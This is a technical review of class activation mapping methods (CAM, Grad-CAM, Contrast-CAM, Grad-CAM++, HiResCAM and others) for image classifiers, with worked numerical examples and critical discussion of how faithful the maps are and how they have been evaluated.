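Zhou and colleagues emphasise how close GoogLeNet-GAP's 37.1% error is to AlexNet's 34.2%. Much of this closeness comes from the heuristic, which spends the five guesses on only three classes: a tight and a loose box for each of the first two, and a loose box for the third. The gain of 5.8 percentage points came from trying two box sizes, not from better maps. Zhou and colleagues adopted the heuristic because it helped on the validation images, so the method made some indirect use of human-drawn boxes. GoogLeNet-GAP also names objects better than AlexNet, and the task rewards naming as well as locating. GoogLeNet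 trained with boxes is a fairer comparison, and its error is about ten points lower than GoogLeNet-GAP's.

Even so, the 42.9% result shows that GoogLeNet-GAP's feature maps contained enough information to place many of the boxes correctly, although the network was trained without object locations.

In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), Choe, Oh and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold such as 20% is misleading because the best value depends on the network and the dataset. They scored only the map for the correct class and used the best threshold for each method. Under these rules, five later methods designed to improve on CAM made little difference. Their averages across three datasets ranged from 1.1 points worse than CAM to 0.2 points better.

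### From grid cells back to pixels

Zhou and colleagues write that an entry of the map "directly indicates the importance" of the activation at that grid cell for the classification. This is right in one sense for the last convolutional layer, because the entry is exactly what the cell adds to the class score. They then enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and treat it as showing which regions of the image were most relevant, but the formula doesn't justify that step.

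Enlarging the map spreads 196 values over 50,176 pixels, or one value for every 256 pixels. The heat map's smooth outlines come from interpolating between these values, so they are not evidence that the network distinguished neighbouring pixels.

A bigger problem is that even a cell in the corner can depend on every pixel in the image. The kernel sizes and strides determine a cell's receptive field, which is the region of the image that can affect it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) covers this kind of calculation. With the values that Szegedy and colleagues list for GoogLeNet, plus the layer added for CAM, the receptive field is 459 pixels wide, while the image is only 224 pixels wide.

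In practice, most of a cell's information probably comes from nearby pixels. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that a pixel's influence falls off roughly like a bell curve with distance from the centre of the receptive field, so the pixels with much influence fill only a fraction of the field. This helps to explain why the maps locate objects as well as they do, but it does not prove that a particular entry comes from the patch of pixels beneath it.

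Karjauv found signs that cells carry information from elsewhere in the image. In 55% of ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt's top class was correct in at least one cell outside the box around the object. Covering the object reduced this to 35%. For Swin, a network whose image patches exchange information with one another, the figure fell from 89% to 36%. Some background cells had therefore probably been responding to the object, although covering part of a photograph also makes it unlike the training images.

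One of Karjauv's examples shows how hard these changes can be to interpret. In a photograph of a garden spider on its web, ResNet-50's top class for the cells on the web was "spider web". Covering the spider changed the top class for some of these cells to "garden spider". The same happened in a version of the photograph from which an image generator had already removed the spider, so the covering itself seems to have affected the neighbouring cells.

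For the same reason, covering the top left of the photograph could also change the activations in the other three cells, so the score would not necessarily fall by the 6 shown in the top left of the dog map. Finding the effect takes an experiment, such as covering the region or building a network that takes no input from it.

### Why good localisation does not prove that a map explains the label

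A map can locate objects well without containing any information about the network. Choe and colleagues tested a blob fixed at the centre of every image. It gave a correct box for 52.5% of ImageNet photographs, while CAM averaged 63.5% over three networks. On photographs of birds, the blob scored 59.7% and CAM 68.8%. Much of a good localisation score can therefore arise because people tend to put the subject in the middle of a photograph.

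Conversely, a faithful map can be a poor guide to the object, as with the wolf classifier that relied on snow. Choe and colleagues note that photographs of ducks show water more often than ducks' feet, so a faithful map may mark the water and leave out the feet. Karjauv found that when the ball was covered in photographs of basketballs, the network MaxViT still had "basketball" as its top class in at least one background cell in 98% of them, apparently because of the players and the court.

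Individual grid cells may classify an object correctly when the network as a whole does not. ImageNet-A is a collection of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. EfficientNet labelled only 3.8% of them correctly, but the correct class came first in at least one grid cell in 30.6%. This is a lenient measure, since each photograph has 49 cells, but it suggests that a correct result in some cells is sometimes lost when the scores are averaged. A map of the correct class could mark the object in such a photograph without explaining why the network gave the wrong label.

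Zhou and colleagues have better evidence that the marked regions are useful for classification. They trained a classifier on GoogLeNet-GAP's features to recognise 200 species of bird, and it classified 63.0% of the test photographs correctly. When they used the maps to crop the photographs around the bird and trained the classifier again on the crops, accuracy rose to 67.8%, compared with 70.5% using boxes drawn by people. The crops clearly kept information that distinguishes the species. But because the second classifier was trained on the crops, its accuracy does not show that the first one relied on the same regions in the whole photographs.

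## Grad-CAM: heat maps for networks that were not built for them

Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain networks such as VGG-16 and AlexNet to make class activation maps for them. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues removed this requirement with *Grad-CAM*, which takes the weights from gradients and leaves the network unchanged.

### From gradients to a heat map

The method has four steps:

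1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in the last convolutional layer.
2. Average the gradients over the cells of each feature map, which gives one weight per map.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
4. Replace negative totals with zero, as a ReLU does.

With $f_{k,i}$ for the activation of feature map $k$ at cell $i$, $S_c$ for the class score and $Z$ for the number of cells, the weights and the map are

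$$\alpha_{c,k} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_{k,i}}, \qquad L_{c,i} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, f_{k,i}\Big)$$

On a network built for CAM, the class score is $\sum_k w_{c,k}\sum_i f_{k,i}$. The gradient of the score with respect to any activation in map $k$ is therefore $w_{c,k}$, and so is the average over all cells. If the network averages each feature map instead of summing it, the gradient is $w_{c,k}/Z$. This divides the whole heat map by $Z$, which makes no difference once the map is scaled for display. Grad-CAM then differs from CAM only in the final ReLU. In the earlier example with weights of 2 and −1 for "dog", CAM gave 6 and −2 in the top row and 2 and −2 in the bottom row. Grad-CAM gives the same values, except that each −2 becomes 0.

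When fully connected layers follow, the gradient usually varies from cell to cell. Suppose it is 4, 0, 3 and 1 over the four cells of the first feature map. The average is 2, so Grad-CAM uses the same weight as before. Averaging discards the differences between cells, so the map can mark regions that the network did not use. The entries also no longer add up to the class score, because a gradient measures only the effect of small changes.

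Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the features that support the class, because they expected negative cells to belong to other objects. When they left it out, the top-1 localisation error on ImageNet rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. But the cutoff at zero is partly arbitrary. Adding the same amount to both classes' weights in the example left every probability unchanged but turned the right column of the dog map from −2 to 2. The ReLU would therefore erase that column in the original network but keep it in the altered one.

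Two other variations show that localisation error is a poor measure of class sensitivity. Taking the absolute value of each gradient lowered the error to 58.2% but made the maps look slightly worse. Using guided backpropagation's rule at each ReLU lowered it to 59.1% but made the maps less specific to the class. Selvaraju and colleagues also note that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class of object.

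The gradient can also start from outputs other than the score of an image class. In one example, a network that answers questions about pictures was asked for the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for "red" marked the red lower part, the map for "yellow" marked the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. For a captioning network, the gradient started from the probability of the whole caption. One caption mentioned a man and a pizza, and its map marked both but not the woman nearby.

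### Guided Grad-CAM: a heat map multiplied by a reconstruction

On VGG-16, a Grad-CAM map has 14 by 14 cells, so it can mark a cat but not the cat's stripes. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues created Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation picture for the same class. Using the deconvnet instead of guided backpropagation gave similar results but with more artefacts.

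Guided backpropagation pictures barely depend on the class, so the class information in the product comes almost entirely from Grad-CAM. Here is a simplified example with four pixels from a photograph of a cat and a dog:

| | Cat's stripe | Cat's plain fur | Dog's nose | Dog's plain fur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation, either class | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
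| Product for "tiger cat" | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM for "boxer" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Product for "boxer" | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The product for "tiger cat" shows the stripe much more strongly than the plain fur, but this difference comes from guided backpropagation, which gives the stripe the same value for "boxer". Selvaraju and colleagues say that Guided Grad-CAM highlights the stripes and that the stripes are important for predicting "tiger cat". The stripes may be important, but the picture would look the same if the network had relied on the cat's ears or outline. Testing the claim would require blurring the stripes and checking whether the score falls.

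### The localisation results of 2017

The conference version of *Grad-CAM* appeared in 2017. Its main localisation test used an unmodified VGG-16 and followed ImageNet's rules. Selvaraju and colleagues drew the boxes much as Zhou and colleagues had, but set the threshold at 15% of the map's maximum instead of 20%.

| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
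|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM, on a rebuilt VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Gradient saliency map | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% |

The last method, contrastive marginal winning probability, passes probabilities backwards through the network and contrasts the evidence for and against a class.

Grad-CAM clearly beat the two other methods that used the same network. Its top-1 localisation error was slightly lower than CAM's because its network classified more images correctly. When the top label was right, Grad-CAM's box was right about 62% of the time and CAM's about 64%. CAM also had the lower top-5 localisation error. Grad-CAM produced boxes nearly as good as CAM's without CAM's three-point loss in classification accuracy.

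In the pointing game, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30% on a GoogLeNet adapted to COCO, a collection of photographs that often show several objects. These figures are not comparable with ordinary pointing-game scores because Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules. They used each method to make maps for the network's five most probable classes, including any absent from the photograph, and rejected a class if its map's maximum was below a threshold. Rejecting an absent class also counted as a hit.

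The change is sensible, since a method should not mark a zebra when asked to find a bird. But the score now combines the ability to locate classes that are present with the ability to reject those that are absent. If three of the five classes are absent from a photograph, a method that rejects everything scores 60% without locating anything. Both versions of the game also ignore most of the map. Pham (2023), in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, describes an "energy-based" alternative that adds up all the values inside the object's box and divides by the total for the image. A map with its peak on the dog but most of its remaining heat on the sofa would succeed in the ordinary game and score badly on the energy-based version.

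Selvaraju and colleagues also compared each method's maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps order the regions identically, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the network than earlier methods. The order of these scores supports this to some extent, but 0.254 is a weak correlation, and an occlusion map is an imperfect standard.

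Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still located the animals, and the researchers present this as robustness. Nie and colleagues, however, counted it against guided backpropagation that its pictures stayed the same after a similar attack. The cases differ because a map for "tiger cat" only has to show where the evidence for a cat is, and the altered photograph may still have contained plenty. But a convincing map for a class does not mean that the network gives that class a high probability, and explaining the mistake would require the map for "airliner".

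### What people could tell from the pictures

In the first human study in *Grad-CAM*, 43 online workers saw visualisations of photographs containing exactly two kinds of object and had to say which of the two each visualisation showed. The study used 90 combinations of photograph and class and four types of visualisation, and collected nine ratings for each visualisation.

| Picture | Correct answers |
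|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Deconvnet | 53.33% |
| Deconvnet multiplied by Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

*Grad-CAM* reports a gain of 16.79 percentage points over guided backpropagation. However, the short version of *Grad-CAM* confirms that workers chose between the two classes in the photograph, so guessing would give 50%. Guided Grad-CAM scored only 11 points above that. The result still supports the idea that Grad-CAM supplies the class information, since multiplying by its heat map improved both kinds of reconstruction. The study did not test the heat maps on their own.

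In the second study, 54 workers compared visualisations from VGG-16 and AlexNet and rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20. The study used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so the workers had to judge from the visualisations. The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

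Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the pictures help people trust the better network. Participants did prefer that network, but most of the preference also appeared with guided backpropagation, whose pictures reveal little about why a network predicted a class. Participants may simply have preferred VGG-16's cleaner pictures. The study also included no wrong predictions, so it could not test whether the pictures help people notice errors.

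In *HIVE* (2021), participants saw four explanations, one for each of four possible classes, and had to pick the correct class. With Grad-CAM, they were right 71.2% of the time when the network's own prediction was correct and 26.4% when it was wrong, while guessing would give 25%. In other trials, they had to pick the class the network had predicted, and they were right 69.2% of the time when that prediction was correct and 53.6% when it was wrong. The heat maps therefore gave people some idea of what the network had wrongly predicted, but almost no help in finding the correct class. This limits what users can do with the maps, but it does not prove that the maps are bad, since a faithful map of a wrong prediction need not reveal the correct class.

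Other studies tested whether heat maps help people predict a network's behaviour. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) used maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a score among the units of each layer in turn. The maps helped participants learn about some image features that affected the network, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a 2017 experiment with a question-answering network in which heat maps did not improve people's predictions. These results may not carry over fully to Grad-CAM, but they make it unsafe to infer understanding from high ratings.

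### Finding a bias in the training data

One experiment in *Grad-CAM* used a VGG-16 that Selvaraju and colleagues had trained further to tell doctors from nurses. The training set contained the top 250 image search results for each word. The network did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. It labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors.

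The Grad-CAM maps marked faces and hairstyles, so the researchers checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set, and in their examples the maps now marked white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

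This is good evidence that a heat map can suggest where to look for a problem. The map alone did not show that the network was using gender, since a face also shows age and expression. That conclusion also depended on the pattern of errors and the count of training images, and the improvement after retraining supported it. Someone who started with the count could have found the same bias without a map.

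### Counterfactual maps

By changing a sign, Grad-CAM can also show the evidence against a class. Selvaraju and colleagues negate the gradients before averaging them and leave the other steps alone:

$$L^{-}_{c,i} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(-\sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, f_{k,i}\Big)$$

They call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing what is in the marked regions should make the network more confident about class $c$. The map contains exactly the values that the ordinary Grad-CAM map sets to zero. In the dog example, each row of the map is 0 and 2. The shifted weights give identical probabilities but no negative evidence, so their counterfactual map is empty.

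AlRegib and Prabhushankar use the map for a different question. Their photograph shows a bullmastiff and a cat, and the counterfactual map for "bullmastiff" marks the cat. They take this as the answer to "What if the bullmastiff was not in the image?" and say that the network would then have based its decision on the cat. This does not follow. Suppose that the photograph shows a dog and a cat on a rug, and that the features contribute to three class scores as follows:

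| | "Dog" | "Cat" | "Rug" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog features | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat features | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| Rug features | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Score | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Score without the dog features | −4 | 2 | 3 |

The counterfactual map for "dog" marks the cat, because only the cat features lower the score for "dog". But if the dog were gone, the network would predict "rug". The map cannot show this because it uses only the gradients of the dog score.

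Even this table oversimplifies the dog's removal. It keeps the cat and rug features fixed, but they could change too, because each cell of the last layer can depend on most of the image. It also leaves out whatever would fill the gap. The negated gradient comes from the original photograph, with the dog still in it. AlRegib and Prabhushankar say that their explanations are not causal interventions, and they mention another method that substitutes parts of a second image into the first. To find out what the network would output without the dog, one has to change the image, for example by such a substitution, and run the network again.

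### Contrast-CAM: why this class and not that one?

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, adapted Grad-CAM to the question "Why P, rather than Q?" Their method, Contrast-CAM, replaces the class score with a loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. It computes the loss as if Q were the correct label and uses the gradient of that loss to weight the feature maps. For the usual cross-entropy loss, with $P_c$ for the probability of class $c$, this gives

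$$J_Q = -\log P_Q, \qquad \frac{\partial J_Q}{\partial f_{k,i}} = \sum_c P_c\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_{k,i}} - \frac{\partial S_Q}{\partial f_{k,i}}$$

If the network is almost certain of its label, the sum is nearly the gradient for that label. The weights are then the label's Grad-CAM weights minus those of Q, so Contrast-CAM is much like subtracting the cat map from the dog map. In the two-class example, where "dog" had a probability of 88%, it gives 0.88 times that difference, or about 5.3 and 0 in the top row and 1.8 and 0 in the bottom row after the ReLU. A clear advantage over ordinary Grad-CAM is that the shifted weights give the same map, because anything added equally to all the scores cancels out.

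The method needs only one backward pass. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) notes that this makes it considerably faster than earlier contrastive methods, which had to solve an optimisation problem for each explanation.

The added detail depends on the choice of Q. For a bullmastiff, Prabhushankar and colleagues made maps for all 999 other ImageNet classes. Most marked the dog's face, which rules out "golf ball" and "minibus" equally well. The map for "boxer", a similar breed, was more specific and marked the snout. For a convertible, with "coupé" as Q, the map marked the roof. If Q is the predicted class itself, the map shows what limits the network's confidence in that class, which in the bullmastiff photograph was the cat.

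They also applied the method to a network that rates image quality from 0 to 1. It rated a distorted picture of a lighthouse 0.58. The map for "Why 0.58, rather than 0.75?" marked the lighthouse, and the map for "rather than 1?" also marked the cliff and parts of the sky. The loss is the squared difference between the rating and the alternative rating Q, so for a single rating, changing Q changes only the strength and sign of the gradient, not its pattern. Part of the larger area may therefore reflect only stronger values, since the published maps are not rescaled. Some real differences are still possible because the network rates patches separately.

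AlRegib and Prabhushankar illustrate contrastive maps with a network that had learned 14 types of traffic sign. They gave it a sign that prohibits a turn (the article calls it "No-Right" in one sentence and "No-Left" in the next) and asked why the network had not classified it as "stop". A person would point out that the word STOP is missing, but the map marked the bottom left corner. They explain that the stop sign is the only one of the 14 with its many-sided outline, so the network has learned to check that corner for a straight edge. They conclude that the network distinguishes the signs differently from people.

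The explanation is plausible, but the map cannot show that the letters do not matter. Each entry in the map is a weighted sum of activations, so a kernel that detects letters adds nothing on a sign without them, whatever its weight. The network could rely heavily on the word STOP and still produce this map. For the same reason, the map for "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" can mark only features that are present, such as the spoonbill's own neck, and not the missing S-shaped neck. Painting letters on the sign, or changing the shape of its corner, would show which of the two raises the probability of "stop".

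The main weakness of contrastive maps is the lack of measurements. Prabhushankar and colleagues illustrated their method with examples, and in 2022 AlRegib and Prabhushankar wrote that no metrics existed specifically for counterfactual or contrastive explanations. Three years later, Elisha and colleagues found that the usual metrics still neglected contrastive questions, and proposed an evaluation framework that includes them. A suitable test for "Why P, rather than Q?" would change the marked regions and measure the gap between the scores for P and Q, not just the probability of P.

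### Later variants and the questions they address

Much of the later work changes how Grad-CAM weights the feature maps. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018) starts with an example in which three feature maps respond to different parts of an object and are active in 15, 4 and 2 of their 80 cells. If the gradient is 1 at each active cell and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest part is then 7.5 times fainter than the largest because it covers fewer cells. The same can happen when a photograph contains several dogs of different sizes. To keep small regions from fading, Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and sets each map's weight to a weighted sum of the positive ones.

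Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Grad-CAM++ by multiplying photographs by their heat maps and measuring how much the network's confidence fell. The average drop on ImageNet was 36.8% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% for Grad-CAM. In what they describe as a test of trust, thirteen people without knowledge of the field compared maps for 250 photographs and chose the map that best described the object. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 of the 250 points and Grad-CAM 56.08, and the rest went to "same". This test favours maps that cover the whole object, whether or not the network used all of it.

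The complicated weighting may also be unnecessary. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) found weak points in its derivation and showed that Grad-CAM++ gives approximately the same result as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. Pham lists almost equal scores for Grad-CAM (76.4) and Grad-CAM++ (76.3) on a measure that combines the average drop with the consistency and simplicity of the map.

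Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers that develop or analyse such maps. They argue that the maps are not interchangeable, because the methods address different questions:

| Method | How it weights the evidence | Question |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | The classifier's own weights | How much does each cell add to the class score? |
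| Grad-CAM | Average gradients | Which feature maps support the score locally? |
| Score-CAM | The score for the image masked by each feature map | Which masks preserve the score? |
| Ablation-CAM | The drop in score when a feature map is removed | How much does the score depend on each map? |
| LayerCAM | Positive gradients at each cell | Where is the evidence, in finer detail? |
| Finer-CAM | The difference between two class scores | Why this class and not a similar one? |
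| FAM | Contributions to a feature vector | What shaped the network's description of the image? |

Feature activation mapping (FAM) is for networks that describe an image with a list of numbers instead of a label, such as those that recognise the same person in two photographs.

Gradients are fast to compute, but Eshghi and colleagues warn that gradients measure local sensitivity, which is not necessarily what caused the output. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure actual changes in the score, but they require running the network many times. Their results still depend on how one masks the image or removes a feature map.

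*Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It removes the weakest values from a Grad-CAM map and adds a Score-CAM map, weighting each map by how much the image regions it keeps raise the class score above that of a black image. It then compares the result with the Score-CAM map and emphasises pixels where the two agree. Fusion-CAM did better than earlier variants on measures such as deletion and insertion. But Dekdegue and colleagues treat incomplete coverage of the object as a fault, which is true only if the network used the rest of the object. Agreement between the two maps also doesn't prove that they are right, since both use the same feature maps and can share an error.

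Vision transformers require larger changes. They divide an image into patches and represent each as a token, a list of numbers that the network updates using information from the other tokens. The strength of this exchange is called attention. An attention map is easy to display, but Eshghi and colleagues caution that a patch can receive a lot of attention without affecting the final label much. Some methods therefore pass relevance backwards through the whole transformer, including the connections that bypass attention. Others, such as TS-CAM, combine attention with class information from each patch. MCTformer trains the network with a separate token for each class, so each class has its own map.

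The same review covers heat maps for foundation models, large general-purpose networks that people adapt to many tasks. For CLIP, the heat map is computed from the similarity between an image and a piece of text, so it can change with the wording. gScoreCAM makes these heat maps about eight times faster than Score-CAM by using gradients to select the most important feature maps and testing only those.

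Other methods use a foundation model to improve the maps of a separate classifier. One trains the classifier using outlines from SAM, a model that divides images into objects. Another spreads a map over regions that DINO, a model trained without labels, represents similarly. Eshghi and colleagues point out that the resulting maps partly reflect SAM or DINO. A sharp outline around a dog may come from SAM, even if the classifier relied only on the dog's face.

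## Heat maps that mark regions the network did not use

Grad-CAM averages each feature map's gradients over all the grid cells, so it can highlight places that did not support the label, as Draelos and Carin showed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020). This happens when a network uses the same feature differently at different positions. For example, a feature map that detects blue might count towards "boat" near the bottom of a photograph, where there is usually water, and against it near the top.

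### An example with two cells

Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells. The class score is −1 times the first activation plus 5 times the second, so the gradients are −1 and 5. With activations of 4 and 2, the score is 6.

| | First cell | Second cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 2 | |
| Gradient | −1 | 5 | |
| Contribution to the score | −4 | 10 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM, with the average gradient of 2 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

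Grad-CAM's map is brightest at the first cell, although that cell lowers the class score. Setting the first activation to zero would raise the score to 10, and setting the second to zero would lower it to −4. The final ReLU does not correct the mistake, because both of Grad-CAM's values are positive.

A single weight can strengthen, weaken or invert a feature map, but it cannot change the ratios between the map's values. If the gradients have a positive average, Grad-CAM would make the first cell twice as bright as the second.

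Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and only then adds up the feature maps:

$$H_{c,i} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_{k,i}}\, f_{k,i}$$

In the example, this gives the true contributions of −4 and 10. The usual ReLU then leaves 0 and 10.

### Where the proof applies

HiResCAM is provably exact for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps. Such a layer has a separate weight $w_{c,k,i}$ for every class, feature map and cell. With $b_c$ for the constant added to the score, this gives

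$$S_c = b_c + \sum_i \sum_k w_{c,k,i}\, f_{k,i} = b_c + \sum_i H_{c,i}$$

The gradient of the score with respect to each activation is that activation's weight, so each entry of the map equals the amount that cell adds to the score.

| How the network ends | HiResCAM's entries | Compared with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one fully connected layer (ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet) | Exact contributions | The same map |
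| One fully connected layer with a weight for every cell | Exact contributions | Usually a different map |
| Several fully connected layers (VGG-16, AlexNet) | No guarantee | Usually a different map |

In the first row, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient, so the objection does not apply if the map comes from the layer that feeds the pooling. Cai (2025) points out in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that this is usually not the last convolutional layer, because a normalisation step and a ReLU come between that layer and the pooling. Maps taken before those two steps can differ between the methods even on a ResNet.

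The third row includes VGG-16, the network used in Grad-CAM's main localisation test. A small example shows what goes wrong with more layers. Suppose a ReLU unit adds the activations of two cells, 4 and 2, and subtracts 5, giving a class score of 1. Both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM assigns the cells 4 and 2. These values add up to 6 instead of 1, and removing either cell would lower the score by only 1.

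One useful property holds for every architecture. If a cell cannot affect the score, its gradients are zero, so HiResCAM leaves it blank.

Like CAM, HiResCAM explains one class score at a time, so equal shifts in every class's weights still change its map.

### What people prefer

Draelos and Carin compared the methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. They used versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that ended in one fully connected layer without global average pooling, because the standard versions would have given identical maps.

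They first measured the distance between each map and the locations the network had used. On the ResNet-34 version, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's was always 0 by definition, because the proof treats the HiResCAM map as the correct answer. The Grad-CAM distances show that averaging altered the maps for every class in networks that nobody had tampered with, but not whether the heat moved to the wrong object or only spread out a little.

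In a second experiment, 42 online workers compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 combinations of photograph and class. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they judged the Grad-CAM map more focused in 80% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 13%. Grad-CAM's maps also matched the objects' outlines slightly better, with an average overlap of 31.8% on the ResNet-34 version, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM's.

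The less accurate maps therefore looked better. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging spreads the heat over more of the object than the network used. Because less accurate maps can look better, there is good reason to distrust studies that ask people which map best describes the object, such as the trust test for Grad-CAM++.

Averaging can also make a network look worse than it is. In two chest scans, Grad-CAM marked the heart and body wall as the evidence for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM maps for the same network marked the lungs.

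### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested the problem more directly by blocking a network's access to part of the image, so that any heat in that part was a mistake.

They began with theory. Their simplest network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer, whose weights for the lower half of the feature maps are all zero. The kernels and the remaining weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If there are $V$ kernels, and $V$ is more than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at cell $i$ is at least

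$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m_i \rVert$$

Here $m_i$ is the patch of the image under the cell, and $hw$ and $h'w'$ are the numbers of cells in a feature map before and after pooling. The bound is above zero wherever the patch is not completely black. The bound is the same for the upper and lower halves because Grad-CAM applies each feature map's average weight to both.

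The theorem guarantees a positive value only on average over many random networks, and a particular network may leave a cell blank. The average weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the total at any cell before the ReLU is too. The ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem also describes a network before training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work showing that some networks stay close to their starting weights, but they did not rely on this and also trained a larger network.

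The network was a modified VGG-16 without the last max-pooling step, so its final feature maps had 14 by 14 cells. In the first fully connected layer, the researchers fixed the weights for the lower nine rows of cells at zero, then trained the network on ImageNet as usual. Pixels near the boundary could still affect the cells above it through the convolutions. Only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, or 24%, had no influence at all. The researchers call this area the dead zone.

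The mask lowered the network's top-5 accuracy from 90.4% to 87.0% and its top-1 accuracy from 71.5% to 66.5%. The researchers think the loss was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle.

For the test, they made two sets of 100 images, with one image for each of 100 animal classes. Every image had an animal in the dead zone and another of the same class above it:

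- For STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another.
- For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to make pictures of one animal on top of another, which avoided the visible join.

Each heat map's score is the size of its values in the dead zone as a percentage of the size of its values overall, where size is the square root of the sum of squares. A map that is zero throughout the dead zone scores 0%, and a completely uniform map would score about 49%.

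| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM put some heat in the dead zone, because the others multiply a whole feature map by one number. If a feature map responds to fur and the upper animal's fur supports the label, the heat map also marks the lower animal's fur. Enlarging the map cannot explain this heat, since the dead zone begins more than five cells below the boundary of the mask.

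Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM avoid gradients but have the same problem, because they still use one weight per feature map. Eigen-CAM did worse than a uniform map would have. It finds the main pattern in the activations without using the class score, so its map cannot reflect the mask.

The size of these errors is harder to judge. A score of 22.7 means that the dead zone contains about 5% of the map's total squared intensity, much less than its share of the image. The test images were also unfavourable to the methods, because the second animal activated the same features as the first, whereas an ordinary photograph might have only grass in its place.

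HiResCAM's perfect score follows from its formula, since the mask makes the gradients zero in the lower nine rows of cells. The score does not test the proof, because this network has several fully connected layers. However, HiResCAM made the opposite mistake by leaving the bottom 61% of the image blank, although only 24% had no influence on the network. The masked cells could not affect the label, but pixels in the rest of the blank area could, through the unmasked cells above.

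### The same test on a grid of photographs

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele had already found another way to guarantee that part of an image has no influence on a score. Their DiFull test arranges four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid. Each goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier, so the score for the top left photograph cannot depend on the other three.

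In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), the same researchers put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners. They tested VGG19 and ResNet152 on confidently classified ImageNet photographs and made 2,000 maps with each method. When used to explain the score of the top left photograph, Grad-CAM marked both corners. Layer-CAM did not, nor did multiplying the activations by their gradients, as HiResCAM does.

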